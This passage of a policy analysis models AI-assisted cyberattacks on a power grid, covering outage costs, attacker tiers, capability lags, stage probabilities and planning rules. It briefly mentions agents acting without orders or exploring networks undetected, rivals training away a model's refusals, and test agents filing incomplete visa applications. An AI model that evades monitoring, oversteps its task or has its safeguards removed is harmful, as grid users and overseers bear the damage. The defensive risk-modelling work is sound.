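6. Break the attack into broad stages and find the bottleneck.
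7. Give every estimate a range and a level of confidence.
8. Name the warning signs that would change an estimate.
9. Review the threat model when AI reaches a stated capability, whatever the date.

The stages should stay broad. Generous and colleagues point out that usefully warning about a class of threats is often easier than working out in detail how to create one. A document that explained a working attack would also help anyone who stole it.

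### Harms, attackers and routes

The operator's main asset is a steady supply of electricity. To compare outages, it needs a rough cost for each day that one person goes without power. Published scenarios imply very different costs. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's imagined hackers blacking out 15 American states. According to Fortune (2015), 93 million people would lose power, and a blackout of about four days would cost $243 billion, or roughly $650 per person per day. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion of damage would require a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week, or about $140 per person per day.

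| Illustrative outage | Person-days without power | Cost at $140 to $650 per person-day |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 people for six hours | 50,000 | $7 million to $33 million |
| 5 million people for two days | 10 million | $1.4 billion to $6.5 billion |
| 30 million people for a week | 210 million | $29 billion to $137 billion |

GovAI's blackout would be about 10,000 times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. The worst attack on record therefore caused around 70,000 person-days of disruption, close to the smallest outage in the table. The table's cost for the largest outage may be too low. When Lloyd's doubled the number of generators that hackers disabled in its scenario, the loss more than quadrupled to $1 trillion. The operator should also count deaths and military effects separately from money, since a rival that cut the power at the start of a war might care most about delaying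 troops.

RAND's report on securing model weights grades attacks by the attacker's operational capacity (OC), from OC1, an amateur's attempt, to OC5, a top-priority operation by one of the most cyber-capable states. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this scale in nine models of AI-assisted attacks. It places sabotage of infrastructure at OC4 and leaves out amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic. Leaving them out looks optimistic after the July 2026 attacks on water utilities, which required only modest capability, so the threat model for a badly defended site needs to include the lower tiers too.

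The scale grades operations rather than organisations, so the rival needs two entries. Its routine intrusions might be OC4, while sabotage to prepare for a war could be OC5, with roughly the 1,000 experts and $1 billion that Thiergart and colleagues assume. The operator should also list AI agents that act without orders. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model inside a laboratory as a kind of insider threat, and any agent with access to the operator's network could be treated the same way.

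The simplest assumption is that the rival runs a model trained by its own developers. Using an American service through a false account and running stolen model weights should be separate cases, because either can temporarily remove the rival's lag. The software that lets a model carry out an attack is also getting easier to find. Defence24's *CIA and ODNI intelligence systems hacked* (2026) reports that the FBI warned on 13 November about ARTEX, an open-source AI framework that several groups had used in attacks since at least August. A year earlier, the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 had to build its own framework. A New York Times reporter's sources believe that intruders also used ARTEX to breach an unclassified CIA system in November, but nobody has confirmed this or the early hints that China was responsible.

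### What the rival's model can do

The operator should look first for tests on systems like its own. The security company Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model and 5.2% for the best American one.

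A rival with the 36% model could try again. If attempts are independent, five of them give an 89% chance of at least one workable plan, about the same as a single attempt by a leading model. Planning alerts no one, so the extra attempts add almost no risk. But someone has to recognise which of the five plans are workable, and that may take an expert.

Planning an attack is also far from causing a blackout. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. The study did not show that AI could choose a target or carry out an attack without human direction. However, Frenos used fairly simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder thinks better software could have raised their scores.

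Three other models that Frenos considered frontier succeeded in only 18% to 32% of attempts. Because Frenos did not name the models, outsiders cannot check whether these three lacked the ability or refused the task. The difference matters to the operator because a rival that controls a model's weights can train away its refusals. The fourth step therefore calls for tests with safeguards off, like the joint British and American test of July 2026.

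China's lag was estimated at three to eight months, so the operator can adjust for it by looking up what the best American models could do that long ago. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 eight months before December 2026, and it finished a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts. That is a reasonable minimum for the rival's own model. The operator should use the best public models of September, three months before December, as the maximum.

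The operator's testers also need to know how the rival's model compares with theirs. If time horizons double every *d* months, a model that is *L* months behind the frontier has a horizon of *H* × 2^(−*L*/*d*), where *H* is the horizon of the best model. Dividing the attacker's horizon by the defender's cancels *H*:

ratio = 2^((defender's lag − attacker's lag) / doubling time)

In February 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. Suppose slow procurement has left the operator with a model 18 months behind the frontier, while the rival's is four to seven months behind. The gap of 11 to 14 months is between two and three doublings, so the rival's model can handle tasks about five to eight times as long. If faster procurement cut the operator's lag to one month, its model could handle tasks about 1.6 to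 2.4 times as long as the rival's.

The ratio depends heavily on the doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the February trend when they appeared in April. If the doubling time were three months, the rival's advantage over the slow operator would be 13 to 25 times. The rival's lag matters less. With the original doubling time, widening the range for the lag to three to eight months gives an advantage of four to nine times.

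The ratio can help the operator decide how recent a model its testers need, but not how much harm to expect, because the length of a task doesn't determine the damage it does. An attacker can open an exposed controller and stop a pump in minutes, or spend weeks inside a network and leave with only documents. The ratio also doesn't account for what the operator's engineers know about their own grid.

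### Finding the bottleneck

The unconstrained adversary is the same rival without the political restraints. It still needs money, chips, skilled staff and a way into the network, and electrical equipment behaves the same whichever AI model the rival runs. The threat model still includes fear of retaliation, but the operator should give it less weight in a crisis, when the rival may already expect a war.

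The chances below are invented. Each assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier stages.

| Stage | Chance without AI | Chance with the rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the operator's office network | 60% | 90% |
| Reach the systems that control the grid | 30% | 50% |
| Learn how to cause an outage | 40% | 70% |
| Cause a large outage | 20% | 30% |
| Keep the power off for a week | 5% | 6% |

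The chance of a large outage, which is the product of the first four probabilities, rises from 1.4% to 9.5%. The chance of a week-long blackout rises from 0.07% to 0.57%. No stage's probability rises by more than 30 percentage points, but the attacker becomes six to eight times as likely to succeed.

The attacker has most to gain from improving at the bottleneck. Perfecting its methods of entry would raise its overall chance of causing a week-long blackout by only a ninth, while finding a reliable way to keep the power off would raise that chance almost seventeenfold. Halving the attacker's chance at any stage halves the overall chance, so the operator should spend wherever halving is cheapest. That might mean isolating the control systems or practising how to restore power by hand.

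GovAI looked at two ways of causing a $100 billion blackout: damaging critical equipment, and triggering and sustaining a cascade of failures. It found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. Attackers appeared to be limited by operational capacity, meaning the ability to run so large an operation. This is only partly reassuring, because a large number of agents might supply some of that capacity. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had organised them. The operator should therefore watch how many agents a rival can coordinate, as well as how capable each one is.

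AI may also make attackers more patient. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told reporters that agents can already explore a network without necessarily triggering alerts, which would make the middle stages of an attack harder to notice. Sabin notes that industrial systems may react badly to unexpected traffic, so the operator should not assume that the 90% of attempts that fail are harmless.

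The operator can itself use AI to study the last two stages. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes a model from Argonne and other American national laboratories that explores the possible states of a power grid. In demonstrations, it ran calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Such a tool could show the operator which combinations of failures would be hardest to recover from. It would be just as useful to a rival, so the operator would have to guard the tool and its data as carefully as the control room.

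### Ranges, confidence and published models

Murray and colleagues combine the stages of an attack with three other factors:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

If the rival makes one serious attempt every five years, with a 9.5% chance of success and the costs of the two-day outage above, the expected harm is $26 million to $123 million a year. The same calculation for a week-long national blackout gives $33 million to $155 million. A planner who considered only the worst case would overlook a smaller outage that contributes nearly as much to the expected harm.

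Because the four factors are multiplied together, small gains and small errors compound. If AI raised each factor by 30%, the expected harm would almost triple. If each factor could typically be wrong by a factor of two, multiplying the four highest values would give an answer 16 times too large. But independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error in the result would be about fourfold. Analysts usually estimate this error with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range thousands of times and records the spread of results. The simulation does not help when the factors share an error. If the operator is wrong about the rival's lag, its estimates for every stage may be wrong in the same direction, as the forecasts of Soviet missiles were.

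*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general method, and Murray and colleagues apply it to cyberattacks. They first estimate the risk when attackers get no useful help from AI. Experts then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty on two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine experts did this for one scenario, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. To produce estimates in larger numbers, Murray and colleagues used language models to play the part of experts.

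The AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain, especially for more capable AI. An operator that automated its threat model this way might be falsely reassured about the models it should worry about most.

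Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but some of their comparisons are still useful. AI seemed to help attackers most with gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage, so the invented figures above may be too optimistic about the last stage. Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, much like the unconstrained adversary, but a planner still has to work out when a particular rival will reach a given level of capability.

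An earlier, narrower exercise, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked eleven experts about one part of an attack, developing and deploying malware. They started from a 25% chance of success without a language model and thought the models of the time might add 5–10%. Those models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result now mainly shows how modest the help looked in early 2025.

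GovAI instead starts from $100 billion of damage and works backwards to what an attacker would need to cause it. This suits rare disasters better, because no attack on that scale has happened to provide a starting figure. For common crimes such as ransomware, the method of Murray and colleagues is easier to check because there are plenty of past cases.

The operator should record its confidence beside each range. It can have moderate confidence that the rival's own models are three to eight months behind, since outsiders have tested many of them. It should have very little confidence in the 6% estimate of the chance that an attacker who had caused a large outage could keep the power off for a week. Readers can then see which figures rest on tests and which are guesses.

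### Choosing a plan under uncertainty

Even a careful estimate may leave the government unsure whether the rival is near parity with the frontier or far behind it. Suppose that preparing for parity costs 10 units and preparing for a long lag costs 2. If the government prepares for a long lag and the rival turns out to be near parity, the damage costs a further 60. With *p* as the probability of parity, the expected costs are:

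- 10 for the parity plan, whatever the rival has
- 2 + 60*p* for the long-lag plan

The parity plan is cheaper when 10 < 2 + 60*p*, or when *p* is above about 13%. A government could therefore think parity quite unlikely and still be right to prepare for it. These costs are invented, and the threshold would change a good deal with different ones.

| Change to the figures | Parity planning pays above |
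|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Being wrong costs 600 | 1.3% |
| Being wrong costs 20 | 40% |
| Preparing for parity costs 30 | 47% |
| Preparing for parity prevents only half the damage | 27% |

The probability of parity also depends on the operation. Attackers have already used hosted Claude and GPT models, so the chance that a rival has help from a frontier model is probably well above 13% for a short intrusion. It is lower for a long campaign because the supplier would have more time to notice.

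Planners usually have more than two choices. Isolating the control systems and practising manual restoration might cost 4 and reduce the damage from 60 to 15, because both measures work against any model. This plan would have the lowest expected cost if the probability of parity were between about 4% and 40%. That range is wide enough that the government might not need to settle how far behind the rival is.

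Planners who would rather not name a probability can use a rule called *minimax regret*. A plan's regret in a given scenario is how much worse it does than the best plan for that scenario. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across all scenarios is smallest.

| Plan | Cost if the rival is near parity | Cost if it is far behind | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare for parity | 10 | 10 | 8 |
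| Prepare for a long lag | 62 | 2 | 52 |

Minimax regret favours preparing for parity, because that plan's maximum regret is 8, compared with 52 for the other plan. With only these two plans, the rule leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of parity, so planners who use it to avoid guessing a probability are in effect assuming a high one. The rule would therefore favour the parity plan for every set of costs in the earlier table, including the one where that plan is better only if the chance of parity is above 47%.

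The rule is also sensitive to which cases planners include. Suppose they add a case in which the adversary has a secret model strong enough to defeat the parity preparations and do the same damage of 60, and they also add a plan costing 30 that would stop it. The parity plan's largest regret is now 40, and the long-lag plan's is still 52. The new plan's is only 28, so a planner using minimax regret would choose it and triple the budget, even if the secret model has one chance in a thousand of existing. Sceptics object to worst-case planning for this reason. A government that uses the rule should require some evidence before it adds a case.

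### Warning signs and reviews

A warning sign is useful only if the operator has decided beforehand what it would change. For the electricity operator, the list might include:

- *An open-weight model completes a full simulated attack on an industrial network.* The operator raises its estimates for the middle stages.
- *A leading laboratory reports the theft of model weights.* The operator sets the rival's lag to zero until newer models replace the stolen one.
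- *Investigators find intruders waiting inside the operator's network or a supplier's.* The operator treats entry as complete.
- *The rival's developers stop publishing their best models.* The operator widens its range for the lag, because it can no longer test what the rival has.

The operator should also write down how likely they would be to see each sign if the danger were real. A public test result is hard to miss, while a theft could go unnoticed for months.

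Warnings tend to come late. The FBI's alert about ARTEX appeared about three months after the first known attacks. An operator that needs six months to prepare would therefore need nine months' notice, which it can get by setting its trigger below the capability level it fears. Suppose it expects serious danger from a model with a time horizon of 20 hours, about as long as a human expert would need for the simulated corporate network in Britain's tests. If time horizons double every 4.7 months, the rival's model would have a horizon of about 5.3 hours nine months earlier (20 / 2^(9/4.7)). If the operator instead tracks the best American models and the rival is four months behind them, it can wait until those models reach about 9.6 hours.

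Fixed review dates cannot keep up with AI progress. Project Armor, the US Energy Department's programme to harden energy sites, is due to last five years. If the February trend continued for that long, time horizons would double almost thirteen times, so a review at the end would come far too late. An annual review is still worth having in case nobody notices that AI has passed a trigger.

### Who could keep it up to date

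A single operator cannot follow every new model and every theft of weights, so it needs a national body to maintain estimates of what adversaries can do. In the United States, one candidate is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump set up on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal policy on AI. MeriTalk (2026) reports that it has 120 days to submit its recommendations, which puts the deadline at 1 February 2027.

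The Force has some advantages for this work. Its head, Jay Clayton, is also director of national intelligence, so he can ask intelligence agencies which models a rival runs. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), the Force will examine how companies report AI-related breaches. Clayton is considering mandatory reports from developers, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a government website during tests. Mandatory reports would give threat models better evidence than the few cases companies now choose to publish.

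But the Force's main job is to recommend policy, and Trump also told it to keep America ahead. A body that promotes a race has an interest in the other side looking threatening, as the Air Force did when it counted Soviet missiles. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office among the Force's members. Trump said the Force would consult critical infrastructure providers, but none of the officials he named runs an agency responsible for the grid.

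Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency who now works at GovAI, proposes a permanent alternative called an AI Threat Fusion Center in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026). It would let intelligence agencies and AI companies share classified information. The companies would report suspicious users and dangerous capabilities, and the agencies would tell them what real adversaries are trying to do. The centre would also run classified tests of frontier models, which would directly cover the fourth step of the procedure.

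Hersman wants strict barriers around the centre. It would do no spying or police work, and regulators and prosecutors could not use what a company told the centre to punish that company. The Super Intelligence Force has no such separation. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on it, and the Justice Department has set up a task force to coordinate its own AI enforcement. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that this task force is also the department's main point of contact with the Force. A company might hesitate to describe a near miss to people who could prosecute it, although mandatory reporting would leave it less choice.

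The proposal has drawbacks for an electricity operator. Hersman would start with biological threats and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because, she argues, cyber defenders already have channels for sharing information. She may be right about the greater need, but electricity operators would have to wait. Only a few American citizens would have clearance to see the most sensitive material. Everyone else would depend on versions with the secrets removed, which would have to arrive quickly to be useful because frontier AI advances so fast.

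An operator outside the United States would get even less. Hersman expects the centre to work with Britain's AI Security Institute and perhaps later with the other Five Eyes countries, and she warns that most other states will fall further behind the United States and Britain in what they know. Most governments will therefore have to estimate their rivals' capabilities from public tests. They can still assess their own weaknesses as well as anyone, because the operator's engineers know best which systems they cannot patch and how long they would need to restore power by hand.
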